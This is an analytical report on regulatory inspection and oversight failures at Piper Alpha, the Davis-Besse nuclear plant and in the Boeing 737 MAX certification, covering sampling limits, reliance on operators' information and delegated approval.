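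Inspectors rarely see a random sample. As in the Gulf of Mexico, an inspector who arrives by helicopter seldom surprises anyone, so the crew can tidy up first. The host also tends to choose which files and which parts of the plant he sees. Suppose that 5 percent of all permits are faulty, but only 1 percent of those in the folder he is given. The first row of the table then applies, and even a sample of 60 permits would more likely than not show no faults. The inspector would gain much more from choosing the permits himself than from tripling the sample.

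Faults also cluster. If one careless supervisor writes most of the bad permits, or if standards slip at night, an auditor who checks 20 permits from a single day shift learns little about the rest. The night shift restarted pump A, and Macleod and Richardson suggest that managers ask themselves when they last audited a critical procedure on the night shift.

Checking permits on paper has a further weakness that no sample size can fix. A fully signed permit looks the same whether or not the operator went to inspect the job. The two permits for pump A might each have passed as correct, because the danger came from the lack of a link between them. An inspector who drew 20 permits at random from a file of 1,000 would have about one chance in 2,600 of drawing both permits in a particular pair, and would still have to notice that they concerned the same machine.

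Blackmore and Shannon, who worked for the regulator that took over offshore safety after the disaster, give examples from two North Sea construction projects. On one, auditors found complete quality records for a fire detection system that nobody had installed. On the other, the records were complete for isolation valves fitted upside down. The emergency shutdown system that received signals from those valves could not work, although it had a full set of test documents.

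Watching the work is better than reading about it, but an inspector's presence can affect how the work is done. According to a separate National Academies report, federal inspectors witnessed 9.3 percent of 78,813 safety tests in a year at one large operator in the Gulf of Mexico. That is more than 7,000 tests, which would have been a large enough sample if they had been representative. But crews presumably take more care when an inspector is standing beside them, and the regulator had only the operator's records for the other nine-tenths.

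### Would a longer inspection have found it?

Occidental or the Department of Energy could correctly reply that no inspection in June could have found pump A's relief valve missing, because workers removed it in July. The inspector could have spent a month aboard, left on July 5, and seen nothing wrong with the valve.

But the missing valve was one result of a habit that an inspector could have found in June. The crew changed shifts twice a day. Occidental's procedure required maintenance workers and operators to meet, inspect the worksite and sign off permits together, but the operators were busy with their own handover at that hour, so the maintenance workers signed the forms and left them behind. An inspector who stayed for one evening handover and then walked to two or three of the worksites might well have noticed. The crew could have followed the procedure because he was watching, but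 they would have had to do so on every job he might choose. He could also have asked them about it, since at least one technician had been willing to complain to senior managers a few months earlier.

The department also had a specific reason to ask about handovers, since its investigation of Sutherland's death had led to a prosecution over communication between shifts. A visit nine months later was an obvious chance to check whether they had improved.

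Some evidence suggests that a different method does find such faults. Blackmore and Shannon describe an early 1990s audit of a multinational company with several North Sea installations. The auditors found that workers were not applying the permit system correctly, that nobody controlled which valves were locked, and that leak testing was inadequate and inconsistent. On Piper Alpha, too, the permits were unreliable, pump A's isolation valves had no locks, and nobody leak-tested the plate. The officials who reported the audit were describing their own technique and naturally chose a success, but the example does show that outsiders could discover this combination of faults before an accident.

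More time spent checking equipment would probably have revealed the blocked sprinklers but little about the permits. The permit problem would have had a good chance of coming to light if the extra hours had gone to following jobs and talking to the night shift. It is less certain that exposing the problem would have saved the platform, because Occidental had already heard about it from a court and its own employee.

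### Inspecting the managers

Cullen concluded that regulators should mainly test how an operator manages safety. An inspector who finds an unsigned permit can have it signed, but the next permit may also be unsigned. If he asks why nobody noticed, he may learn that the workers were never properly trained, that no manager checks the forms, or that the handover leaves no time for them. Fixing one of those causes improves hundreds of future permits. This approach also suits a regulator with few staff. Cullen wanted operators to audit their own safety management and the regulator to review a selection of those audits, as part of the safety case regime that followed.

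Blocked sprinklers and bare steel were hardware problems, and he still wanted inspectors to look at equipment. They would visit platforms to check that the system produced good results, and he thought that some detailed technical rules should remain.

The approach can also revert to checking paperwork, because a company's management is harder to observe than a valve and the easiest evidence of it to obtain is a manual. Trevor Evans of the Institution of Chemical Engineers warned that companies must not treat a permit system as a "charm" or as an excuse for not monitoring the workplace, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Industry Embraces Cullen Report Recommendations* (1990). Blackmore and Shannon advised auditors, "Audit what people do, as well as what they write".

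Hansard records an objection from the MP Mo Mowlam when Wakeham presented Cullen's findings to Parliament. Occidental had kept leaving the fire pumps on manual after its auditors told it to stop, so Mowlam asked how anyone could know that the new safety audits would work. Wakeham replied that operators would have to include arrangements for auditing in their safety cases and that the regulator would see that the audits happened, but he did not explain what would make a company act on the auditors' findings.

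## Relying on the inspected company's information: Davis-Besse

Inspectors at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant had far more time on site than those who flew out to Piper Alpha. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations inspectors at every operating nuclear plant, and two of them worked at Davis-Besse, on the Ohio shore of Lake Erie. Over about three years they saw several effects of a leak that was destroying the lid of the reactor vessel. They and their superiors mostly accepted the explanations of the plant's operator, FirstEnergy. In the fall of 2001, when the NRC finally asked direct questions about the lid, the company gave false answers.

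### How the acid got through the lid

The reactor heats water to about 600 degrees Fahrenheit at about 2,000 pounds per square inch. The water contains boric acid, which absorbs neutrons and lets operators make fine adjustments to the nuclear reaction. They make larger adjustments with control rods, which pass through 69 tubes, called nozzles, in the reactor vessel's steel lid.

The nozzles are made of a nickel alloy that can crack after years of service. Water that leaks through a crack usually flashes to steam and leaves dry crystals of boric acid, which do not corrode steel. But if some of the water stays liquid, the acid becomes more concentrated as the water evaporates and can quickly eat through carbon steel. In tests in 1987, the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse measured a rate of about 0.4 inches a month, according to GAO. At that rate, acid would get through the 6.63-inch-thick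 lid at Davis-Besse in about 17 months. An NRC inspection team concluded that the corrosion had gone undetected for at least four years.

FirstEnergy found the damage by chance in March 2002. Workers had discovered cracked nozzles and were repairing one when it tipped to one side as they withdrew the cutting machine. They examined the steel around it and found a hole of 20 to 30 square inches, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*. The NRC later estimated that, with only the thin lining holding the water in, the reactor could have run for another 2 to 13 months before the lid failed, though it warned that the estimate was very uncertain. If the lid had failed, the cooling water would have escaped, and preventing a meltdown would have depended on the backup systems.

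### Four signs of a leak

Reactors of this type lose a little water, and operators must track how much of the loss they cannot explain. Until mid-1998, this "unidentified leakage" at Davis-Besse was at most about 0.06 gallons a minute. It then rose to as much as 0.8 gallons, mostly because of a faulty relief valve, which FirstEnergy repaired in 1999. The leakage then settled between 0.15 and 0.25 gallons, at least two and a half times the old level. The NRC's limit was 1 gallon a minute, so its inspectors did not investigate the increase, and they reported that the repair had been effective.

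NRC also had a stricter rule that allowed no leakage through the reactor vessel or its nozzles. A plant that found any had to shut down within 36 hours. But until somebody traced such a leak to its source, it counted as unidentified, and the limit of 1 gallon a minute applied. FirstEnergy later calculated that the nozzle beside the hole had leaked about 0.025 gallons a minute, or 36 gallons a day, which was one-fortieth of that limit. The plant's total leakage was also well below the limit, so an inspector who compared it only with the limit would not have seen that it had more than doubled.

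Even so, the trend alone might not have led anyone to the lid. The daily measurements were so imprecise that they sometimes came out negative, and this nozzle accounted for at most about a quarter of the increase, according to FirstEnergy. The company staffed one of its inquiries into the corrosion with seven of its own employees, five of them from Davis-Besse. Outside experts advised them, including a representative of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's peer-review body.

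A clearer sign was the boric acid that collected on the air coolers in the containment building, which encloses the reactor. The coolers had seldom needed cleaning before 1998, but FirstEnergy had to clean boric acid off them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. The company came to treat the cleaning as routine maintenance, and NRC did not think routine maintenance called for extra inspections. When the plant shut down in 2002, workers removed fifteen 5-gallon buckets of boric acid from the coolers.

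Filters on the radiation monitors normally lasted a month, but between 1998 and 2002 boric acid clogged the monitors hundreds of times. The filters also collected dark particles of rust, which suggested that carbon steel was corroding somewhere. NRC inspectors described this in 1999 reports, but they noted that FirstEnergy was working hard to find the cause. The inspectors called the problem a "distraction to plant personnel".

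The most direct evidence came from the refueling shutdown of April 2000. A FirstEnergy official said he had shown one of NRC's resident inspectors a report with photographs of rust-colored boric acid on the lid. The inspector did not remember the photographs but had no reason to doubt the official. He told GAO that he would not have thought them significant, because he did not know what rust and boric acid might indicate. He also said he had assumed the company would take care of the lid before restarting. His colleague would have made the same assumption. FirstEnergy recorded that workers had cleaned the lid, but they had left much of the acid in place.

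Specialists elsewhere in NRC might have understood the photographs, but nobody sent them the information. Staff did not routinely pass on anything they considered unimportant, and they needed a specialist to tell them that this was important. The regional inspector who oversaw FirstEnergy's examination of the lid in 2000 also did not know about NRC's bulletins and letters on boric acid, although the agency issued only about six such documents a year on all subjects. In spring 2000 NRC restricted its inspection reports to issues of more than minor significance, and the leakage and clogged filters no longer appeared in them.

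FirstEnergy later acknowledged that its staff had recognized each problem but that "no collective significance was recognised", according to Nuclear Engineering International. Each problem had a harmless explanation. Joints above the lid had a history of leaking, which could account for the boric acid, and the company thought the reddish color in the coolers came from corrosion of the coolers themselves.

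NRC had also accepted a 1993 argument by groups of reactor owners that, if acid did attack a lid, plant staff would notice during routine inspections well before it became dangerous. The agency's task force found that NRC had never independently checked some of the key assumptions, including whether plants carried out these inspections properly. At Davis-Besse, staff could see the lid only by pushing a camera through 5-by-7-inch openings. FirstEnergy had put off building better access for more than a decade, mainly because of the cost. Regulators in France took the cracks more seriously and required plants to remove the insulation and examine the nozzles at every refueling.

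### The good-performer loop

NRC consistently rated FirstEnergy a "good performer" while the lid was corroding. NRC's regional office was short of staff and concentrated on plants with known problems. The post of senior engineer responsible for Davis-Besse was vacant for most of the year to June 1998 and again from September 1999 to May 2000, which included the refueling shutdown when FirstEnergy took the photographs. As a result, the plant had fewer hours of inspection than normal. It also received less attention at the meetings where regional managers assessed plants. Their assessments between February 1997 and March 2000 mentioned the leakage only once and did not mention the other signs.

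In April 2000 NRC introduced color-coded ratings, with green for acceptable performance and white, yellow and red for increasingly serious problems. Davis-Besse received only green ratings until workers found the hole. NRC based the colors on its own inspection findings and on figures that the company reported, including the amount of leakage.

This system could make a neglected plant look safe. Suppose two plants have identical faults and inspectors find one fault for every 100 hours of work. If they spend 600 hours at the first plant and 300 at the second, they will record about six faults at the first and three at the second. A manager who uses these results to assign the next year's inspectors will send more of them to the first plant again, and they will again record fewer faults at the second.

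A regulator with too few inspectors should still send most of them to the plants that seem worst, but it risks treating a lack of findings as evidence of safety without considering how hard anyone looked. A low number of employee complaints is similarly ambiguous. NRC received 10 allegations from people at Davis-Besse between 1997 and 2001, compared with an average of 31 at other plants. The workers may have had little to complain about, or they may have been reluctant to speak up. After the discovery, NRC found several weaknesses in the company's program for letting employees raise concerns without fear of retaliation.

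NRC did find one relevant fault in 1999, when it cited FirstEnergy because boric acid had corroded bolts on a valve. The company agreed to improve its corrosion program. Inspectors judged the completed and planned improvements adequate but never checked whether the company made the planned ones. The next year NRC dropped its inspection procedure for corrosion programs because other priorities had left inspectors little time to use it.

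GAO doubted that filling the vacant posts would have been enough. Plant operators typically write several thousand reports a year about conditions that need attention, and inspectors follow up on the ones that seem most important. An extra inspector who did not know what rust on the lid meant would probably have chosen other reports.

### The decision to let the plant keep running

In spring 2001, inspections at Oconee, a nuclear plant in South Carolina, found large cracks around several nozzles. Most earlier cracks had run lengthwise. A crack around a nozzle is more dangerous because it can sever the nozzle, and the pressure in the vessel would then shoot it out of the lid. In August, the NRC asked operators of similar reactors either to shut down and inspect their nozzles by December 31 or to explain why they could safely wait.

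FirstEnergy wanted to wait for a refueling shutdown that would begin on March 31, 2002. Its staff had estimated that a shutdown in January would last 45 days instead of 34 and cost more, mainly because the company would have to buy more expensive replacement electricity.

NRC had good reason to suspect a leak. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked, leaking nozzles, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably did too. A confirmed leak would have required a shutdown. According to GAO, NRC believed it needed direct proof of a leak to order a shutdown on those grounds, but it could get that proof only by shutting the plant down. NRC staff instead drafted a shutdown order on the grounds that the plant might be in a hazardous condition.

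NRC had no specific guidance for such orders, so its staff used five safety principles from the rules for changing a plant's license. In mid-September they concluded that Davis-Besse met only one of them. At the end of November the agency told FirstEnergy that the commissioners had the order and asked whether the company could do anything to persuade the agency not to issue it.

The next day FirstEnergy offered to shut down by February 16. Until then it would lower the reactor's temperature from 605 to 598 degrees and assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle broke. NRC accepted within days. One official described the measures as "window dressing", since such a small drop in temperature would hardly slow the cracks over seven weeks. Staff thought the operator would reduce the risk significantly, but learned after approving the delay that the operator would also have regular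 duties.

In its reply to a draft of GAO's report, NRC (2004) said its lawyers had not objected to the order. GAO accepted that NRC had dropped the order because it believed the risk was acceptable. Some staff had been uneasy, but none had told managers that the cracks were likely to be bad enough to eject a nozzle. NRC's Inspector General concluded that the agency had acted largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown, which NRC disputed. GAO could not settle the question because NRC had kept no record of the key meetings. NRC did not give FirstEnergy a written explanation of its decision until a year later.

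### The disputed risk estimate

NRC had estimated how much the cracked nozzles added to the risk of a damaged reactor core. It put the chance that a nozzle would break off and cause a loss of cooling water at 0.02 per year. FirstEnergy supplied the chance that such an accident would damage the core, 0.0027. Multiplying the two gives:

0.02 × 0.0027 = 0.000054 per year, or about 1 in 18,500

The plant's estimated normal risk of core damage was between 0.00004 and 0.000066 per year, so the nozzles roughly doubled it. Under its guidance at the time, NRC would generally reject a license change that added 0.00001 or more to that risk. GAO therefore concluded that the risk was above the level NRC normally accepted.

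NRC objected that this figure was an intermediate step. The plant would run for only seven weeks before the inspection, so the agency multiplied the figure by that fraction of a year and got about 0.000005, which was within its guidelines. GAO's consultants compared this to excusing someone who drives at 100 miles an hour a tenth of the time, and keeps the car in the garage the rest, because the average speed is only 10 miles an hour. GAO found no mention of the averaging method in NRC's records from before February 2004.

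Both sides accepted that, by NRC's method, the chance of core damage during the seven weeks was about 1 in 200,000. The agency was right that seven weeks of operation carries less risk than a year. But its guidance did not call for averaging the risk over a year, and doing so would let it justify almost any brief danger.

More importantly, the estimate did not consider corrosion at all. NRC replied that it had not expected corrosion on this scale, because leaks at the six similar reactors had left only small amounts of dry crystals and had not damaged the lids. GAO's consultants thought that the agency should have anticipated it from laboratory tests and French experience. An internal NRC memo from 1994 had recognized that leaks could corrode a lid, but concluded that the corrosion would take at least six to nine years to become dangerous. The consultants also noted that NRC had not calculated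 a margin of error, which they thought would have been wide enough to make the estimate of questionable value.

The estimate also depended on what FirstEnergy said about its past inspections of the lid. NRC gave the company no credit for the 1998 and 2000 inspections because their documentation was so poor. It did give credit for a 1996 inspection, which FirstEnergy had described falsely.

### What FirstEnergy told NRC

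In January 2006 the company admitted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to NRC between September and November 2001. The Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2006) lists four such statements in the company's letters. In one, the company said staff had inspected the entire lid in 1996. According to a federal appeals court opinion attached to a filing by NRC (2010), radiation had limited that inspection to an hour, and the engineer in charge, Prasoon Goyal, estimated that he had seen 50 or 60 percent of the lid. In another letter, the company claimed that workers had cleaned the lid in 2000 to prepare for a good inspection in 2002, although the engineer responsible knew that they had left substantial deposits.

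The court opinion also describes how employees drafted the first letter. Andrew Siemaszko, the engineer who had led the cleaning in 2000, wrote that staff had inspected 95 percent of the nozzles that year. Goyal questioned the figure, and Siemaszko changed it to a "majority". When Rodney Cook, a contractor who was assembling the letter, asked what "majority" meant, Siemaszko told him 90 percent.

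Siemaszko had earlier tried to get the lid cleaned. In 2000 he placed a hold on it that required action before the plant could restart. David Geisen, an engineering manager, lifted the hold, stating that workers would remove all the deposits first, but they did not. Prosecutors later charged both men with making false statements, including in the captions of photographs they gave NRC. The captions indicated that conditions for inspecting the lid were generally good, according to the Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006).

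Under the agreement, prosecutors would drop the case against the company if it paid $28 million and cooperated. About $4.3 million of this went to community projects, including a wetland restoration and a hiking trail. NRC had separately fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million, the agency's largest fine ever, according to NRC (2006). Together the penalties came to about 5 percent of the $640 million the company spent on the two-year shutdown, mostly for repairs and replacement electricity.

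A jury convicted Geisen in 2007 on three of five counts. He received four months of home confinement and three years of probation, according to the Department of Justice's *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Sentenced for Lying* (2008). Another jury convicted Siemaszko in 2008. He received three years of probation and a $4,500 fine, and could not work in the nuclear industry until February 2012 without his probation officer's approval, according to NRC (2009). An appeals court upheld both men's convictions in 2010. Cook was acquitted, and Goyal and three other employees signed agreements that deferred their prosecution.

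Claims Journal (2008) reported that prosecutors charged none of the company's senior executives. Siemaszko's lawyer, Billie Pirner Garde, argued that his conviction would make nuclear workers less willing to raise concerns. However, according to the Department of Justice (2008), a government investigator testified that Siemaszko had admitted lying to the NRC.

### What honest answers would have changed

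NRC says it would never have agreed to the February date if it had known the condition of the lid, according to the Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying* (2006). The lies probably kept a dangerous reactor running for an extra seven weeks, but they had little effect on the size of the hole. NRC pointed out that a shutdown on December 31 would have revealed the same corrosion, and its task force thought accurate answers that fall might have exposed the damage "a few months sooner".

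The company's false record of cleaning the lid in 2000 also helps explain why the resident inspectors were not worried that year. But NRC knew the facts about the leakage, the coolers and the filters, so deception does not explain its failure to act on them. The agency conceded in 2004 that its oversight should have picked up some of the changes at the plant. Two years later, NRC official Martin Virgilio said the agency had found no case in which any of its staff "did anything wrong", according to The Vindicator's *Nuke plant owners agree to $28M fine*.

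NRC mainly argued in its defense that it must rely heavily on what companies tell it, and that the law requires them to give complete and accurate information. This argument is partly convincing, because the agency oversaw 104 reactors and could not recheck every report. GAO replied that NRC should still verify the information that matters most for safety.

In the fall of 2001, NRC could easily have checked the company's information, because FirstEnergy had videotapes of its past inspections. The company's case for waiting depended heavily on how much of the lid its staff had already inspected. The 1996 tape showed that the camera could not reach the entire lid. A consultant whom FirstEnergy had hired to prepare for the next refueling watched the tapes from 2000 and saw boric acid that in places filled the gap between the lid and the insulation. NRC discussed the inspection date with the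 company for about three months, but GAO found that NRC staff did not independently review the results of the earlier inspections. The 1996 tape would have discredited the only past inspection that NRC counted in FirstEnergy's favor, though it probably could not have shown the hole, which seems to have formed later.

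## Approval delegated to the manufacturer: the Boeing 737 MAX

At Davis-Besse, the regulator relied on the company's information but made the decisions itself, whereas in US aviation the manufacturer's employees also make many of the decisions. Boeing engineers acting for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved much of the evidence for the 737 MAX airliner, which the FAA certified in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people aboard. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, flight-control software that the FAA had never properly understood.

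### Who signs for the FAA

Before airlines can carry passengers in a new model, the FAA must find that the design meets its safety rules. The agency and the manufacturer agree on which rules apply. The manufacturer then writes certification plans explaining how it will show compliance through tests and analysis. Someone must accept each plan and judge the results.

Under delegated certification, a regulator lets a company's employees make some findings of compliance on its behalf. US law allows the FAA to do this. For large manufacturers, the agency uses an Organization Designation Authorization, which covers a unit inside the company. Boeing employs the engineers in its unit, but they act for the FAA when they sign a finding of compliance. The FAA can keep any decision for itself.

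After the crashes, the FAA commissioned the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team of 28 specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, chaired by Christopher Hart, a former head of the US accident investigation agency. According to the team's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people. The FAA office overseeing it had 45, including 24 engineers, and assigned two technical staff to each of Boeing's five airliner programs. The FAA initially delegated about 40 percent of the MAX's certification plans and delegated more as the project went on. It kept the MCAS safety documents at first but later delegated those too.

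### Software for a rare maneuver

Boeing developed the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) because the MAX's engines were larger than those of its predecessor, the 737 Next Generation, and mounted in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. This explanation comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report that the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation.

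Without MCAS, the MAX might have failed the FAA's handling requirements in high-speed wind-up turns, in which a test pilot steadily tightens the turn. MCAS used a sensor that measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If the angle was too high, the flight control computer tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. This changed how heavy the control column felt to the pilot.

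The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS acted on a reading from only one. Because the software did not compare the two, it could not detect a false reading.

During flight tests Boeing found that the MAX also handled unacceptably near a stall at low speed, so it extended MCAS to cover those conditions. Air exerts less force on the tail at low speed, so MCAS had to move the stabilizer farther to have the same effect. Hart described the change in a letter to the FAA as one from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

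The Joint Authorities Technical Review considered this use of the stabilizer new, and found that the rules had never accounted for it. If the FAA's specialists had known the details, they would probably have asked for a separate analysis. That analysis would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots move with the control column. Boeing's engineers did not consider MCAS new, partly because an earlier version was already flying on a military tanker.

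### Four seconds to react

Aircraft designers rate failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and failures with worse ratings must be less likely. Boeing rated the loss of MCAS as minor. The worst rating the review reported for an MCAS failure was hazardous, which requires a probability of no more than 1 in 10 million per flight hour.

To reach that target, Boeing multiplied the chance of a system failure by 1 in 1,000, a standard figure for how often an aircraft flies in a certain range of speeds and maneuvers. With this factor, the system could fail as often as once in 10,000 hours and still meet the target. The reviewers objected that the figure came from FAA guidance on choosing test flights and was not meant for this calculation. A false sensor reading could trigger MCAS in an ordinary climb, as it did in both crashes, so the danger was not limited to the unusual maneuvers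 for which the factor might make sense.

Boeing also counted on pilots to correct a malfunction. It assumed that they would recognize the problem within one second and respond within another three. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so in that time it would move:

0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees

Boeing judged that a pilot could easily overcome this. The four seconds came from FAA instructions to test pilots, who know which failure is coming and deliberately wait a few seconds before reacting. The three-second part dates from at least 1968, and the reviewers found no studies supporting either figure. A NASA experiment with working airline pilots had found much longer reaction times, even when the pilots expected a problem. FAA guidance required a manufacturer to justify its assumed recognition time only if it was shorter than one second.

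In a simulator, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, and called the result "catastrophic". In 10 seconds the stabilizer could move more than twice as far as Boeing had assumed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing did not tell the FAA or its customers about this test, and that no rule required it to.

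Boeing also reasoned that repeated activations were no worse than one, because the crew would return the stabilizer to its proper position each time. But if MCAS moved the stabilizer by 2 degrees and a busy pilot corrected only 1.5 degrees each time, it would be 2 degrees out of position after four activations.

Few of these assumptions were tested realistically. Boeing did not identify MCAS as a system that had to meet the FAA's rule on equipment that pilots use, so nobody designed tests of how crews would cope with it. In a separate test of how the MAX handled with its stabilizer out of position, Boeing used a movement of 0.6 degrees, based on three seconds at the normal electric rate of 0.2 degrees per second. At the MCAS rate, the stabilizer would have moved 0.81 degrees in the same time.

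### A safety assessment that fell behind the design

Revision C of Boeing's requirements for MCAS covered only high speeds. Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. Boeing did not update its safety assessment after Revision C, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented analysis of the risks of the later versions. Boeing had considered high-speed flight the critical case and therefore decided that adding low speeds did not require a new assessment.

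The FAA was poorly placed to notice problems with MCAS. Boeing had adapted many of its documents from those for the previous 737, so the description of MCAS was scattered among them. The FAA received summaries of the hazard analysis too late to influence the design, and the assumptions behind them stayed in Boeing's internal papers. Boeing had briefed some FAA staff on MCAS, but gave fragments of the information to groups that had little contact with each other. The agency's engineers could not have learned from the submitted documents which sensors MCAS used or how far it could move the stabilizer.

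Around the time of Revision D, in early 2016, Boeing also removed the description of MCAS from the draft flight crew manual. The FAA board that decided how much training pilots needed therefore did not fully understand the system. MAX pilots were largely unaware that it existed.

### Changes assessed one by one

The FAA certified the original 737 in 1967, and the MAX was its twelfth derivative. Under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer that modifies an approved design has to reassess only the parts it changes and any parts those changes affect. This saves a great deal of work, and there is usually little reason to re-examine a component with a long record of good service.

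The angle-of-attack sensors, for example, fell outside the reassessment because Boeing had not changed them for the MAX and MCAS did not affect how they worked. But MCAS relied on their readings. A false reading could already confuse the crew with warnings on the earlier 737, and on the MAX it could also make the aircraft dive. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that manufacturers also assess any part that could affect what they had changed.

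Boeing had an analysis of combined failures that might have caught this. For the angle-of-attack sensors, it covered only the worst case, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave a false reading. Boeing had already rated that case catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. Boeing took account of how bad a failure would be but not how often it would happen. If each sensor failed independently on one flight in 100,000, both would fail on the same flight about once in 10 billion flights. The failure of one particular sensor would be 100,000 times as common, and MCAS had made that failure worse.

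When the FAA considered pilot training, it raised a concern that the differences between the MAX and the previous 737, taken together, might require more training than Boeing proposed. Boeing replied that the FAA had never asked it to consider combined effects for its earlier derivatives and that the guidance did not require it. Both points were apparently correct, and the FAA accepted the answer on January 26, 2016.

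### The two crashes

On October 28, 2018, a Lion Air crew in Indonesia flew a MAX from Denpasar to Jakarta with a secondhand angle-of-attack sensor that a mechanic had just installed. The sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, recognized the problem and told the crew to flip two switches that cut electrical power to the stabilizer. The crew landed safely. The captain reported some of the warnings in the maintenance log, but not the movement of the stabilizer or the use of the switches.

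The next morning the same aircraft took off as Lion Air flight 610 with a different crew. MCAS activated more than 20 times as the pilots tried to counteract it while faced with multiple confusing alarms. After 13 minutes the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

Nine days later the FAA issued an emergency order requiring airlines to revise the flight manual to tell crews how to respond when the stabilizer moved by itself. The agency let the MAX keep flying, so safety still depended on pilots recognizing the failure and stopping it in time.

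An earlier case had already given reason to doubt that a change to the manual would be enough. After a crash in 2005, the FAA ordered crews of earlier 737s to put on oxygen masks whenever they heard a particular warning horn. An FAA inspector was later riding with a crew from a major US airline when the horn sounded, and the pilots did not put on their masks. After further similar reports, the agency also required crews to review the procedure before the first flight of the day.

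The procedure for the MAX was harder. If pilots cut the power before returning the stabilizer to its proper position, they had to move it with a hand wheel, which was stiffer at higher speeds and when the stabilizer was further out of position. Training for the MAX did not specifically address this, and Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce the forces on the wheel.

Boeing also knew that a cockpit alert, meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed, did not work on most MAX aircraft. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing concealed this from the FAA and pilots and kept delivering the aircraft.

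On March 10, 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 began giving false readings shortly after takeoff from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed six minutes into the flight, killing all 157 people aboard. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

Sensors fail and mechanics make mistakes, and Boeing had designed a system in which one such failure required a fast and correct response from the crew. Some commentators blamed the airlines and the pilots. Lion Air had a poor safety record, and investigators rejected photographs that its mechanic offered as proof of a proper sensor repair, because they showed a different aircraft. Better maintenance or a more detailed log entry might have prevented the first crash. The first officer on the Ethiopian flight had only 207 hours on 737s, but the captain had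 more than 5,500, and the two Lion Air pilots had more than 5,100 and 4,200.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review also criticized the FAA's method for setting how quickly airlines must fix a known danger. The agency calculates the risk to the fleet until the fix is made and compares it with an allowable level. The reviewers suggested lowering this level to between 10 and 25 percent of normal after a fatal crash, because a second crash from the same cause does far more harm than the first.

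### Whether the aircraft complied

Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the MAX's certification had complied with FAA regulations. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure thought this made matters worse, because a system that could approve such an aircraft under its own rules was "fundamentally flawed".

Other investigators largely agreed that the FAA and Boeing had followed established procedures. The Transportation Department's Inspector General, who audits the FAA, found in February 2021 that they had, AVweb reported. But the Inspector General also found that weaknesses in the FAA's guidance had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, partly because the guidance did not adequately cover adding new technology to an old design. The Joint Authorities Technical Review agreed that the FAA and Boeing had correctly applied the rules when they treated the MAX as a modified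 737 and decided which standards it had to meet.

The review team was less sure that the aircraft met all those standards. It asked the FAA to re-examine compliance with the rules on autopilots, flight manuals and stall tests. For example, the autopilot did not disconnect when the stall warning activated, and the team could not determine how Boeing had shown this was acceptable. The certificate also indicated that the rule on equipment for pilots applied to the whole aircraft, although Boeing had applied it only to parts of it.

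The certification procedure mostly complied with the rules, as claimed, but it is doubtful whether some details of the aircraft did. Even full compliance would not have fixed the main problem, because the rules let Boeing examine each change separately and assume that pilots would respond within four seconds. Hart pointed out in his letter that regulations cannot anticipate every way complex systems interact, so an aircraft can meet all of them and still be unsafe.

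Deception also played a part. In January 2021 the Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group, which assesses how pilots will operate an aircraft and what training they need. Boeing admitted concealing changes to MCAS from the group, according to the law firm Constantine Cannon (2021). Under a deferred prosecution agreement like FirstEnergy's, Boeing had to pay more than $2.5 billion. Only $243.6 million of this was a criminal penalty, according to AINonline's *Boeing To Pay $2.5 billion in Penalties for 737 Max Misdeeds* (2021). Another $1.77 billion was compensation for airlines, and $500 million was for victims' families.

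The concealment helps explain why pilots were not trained on MCAS, but not why the system relied on one sensor or why the safety assessment was out of date. Those faults were in the engineering work, which other parts of the FAA and Boeing's delegated unit were responsible for checking.

### The case for delegation

The FAA could not do all of this work itself. The paperwork for the MAX was enormous, Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft far better than any official, and the agency would have to be many times larger to repeat their work. Most aviation authorities delegate for these reasons. The Inspector General acknowledged that the FAA had historically kept an excellent safety record. In the five years before Hart's letter, the world averaged one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and US airlines had only one passenger death in more than a decade.

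This record is good evidence that delegation is compatible with very safe flying, but weaker evidence that delegation works well, because engines, training and air traffic control have also improved. The US figure also does not reflect the failure of the MAX's certification. It counts only passengers killed on US airlines, and it remained at one because both crashes involved foreign airlines.

The argument about expertise is stronger, and the case of MCAS partly supports it, because someone inside Boeing recognized the danger. In 2016 a Boeing employee authorized to act for the FAA raised concerns about repeated activations and false sensor readings, the two problems that later combined in the crashes. But according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, colleagues dismissed the concerns or failed to investigate them thoroughly, and the employee did not pass them on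 to the FAA.

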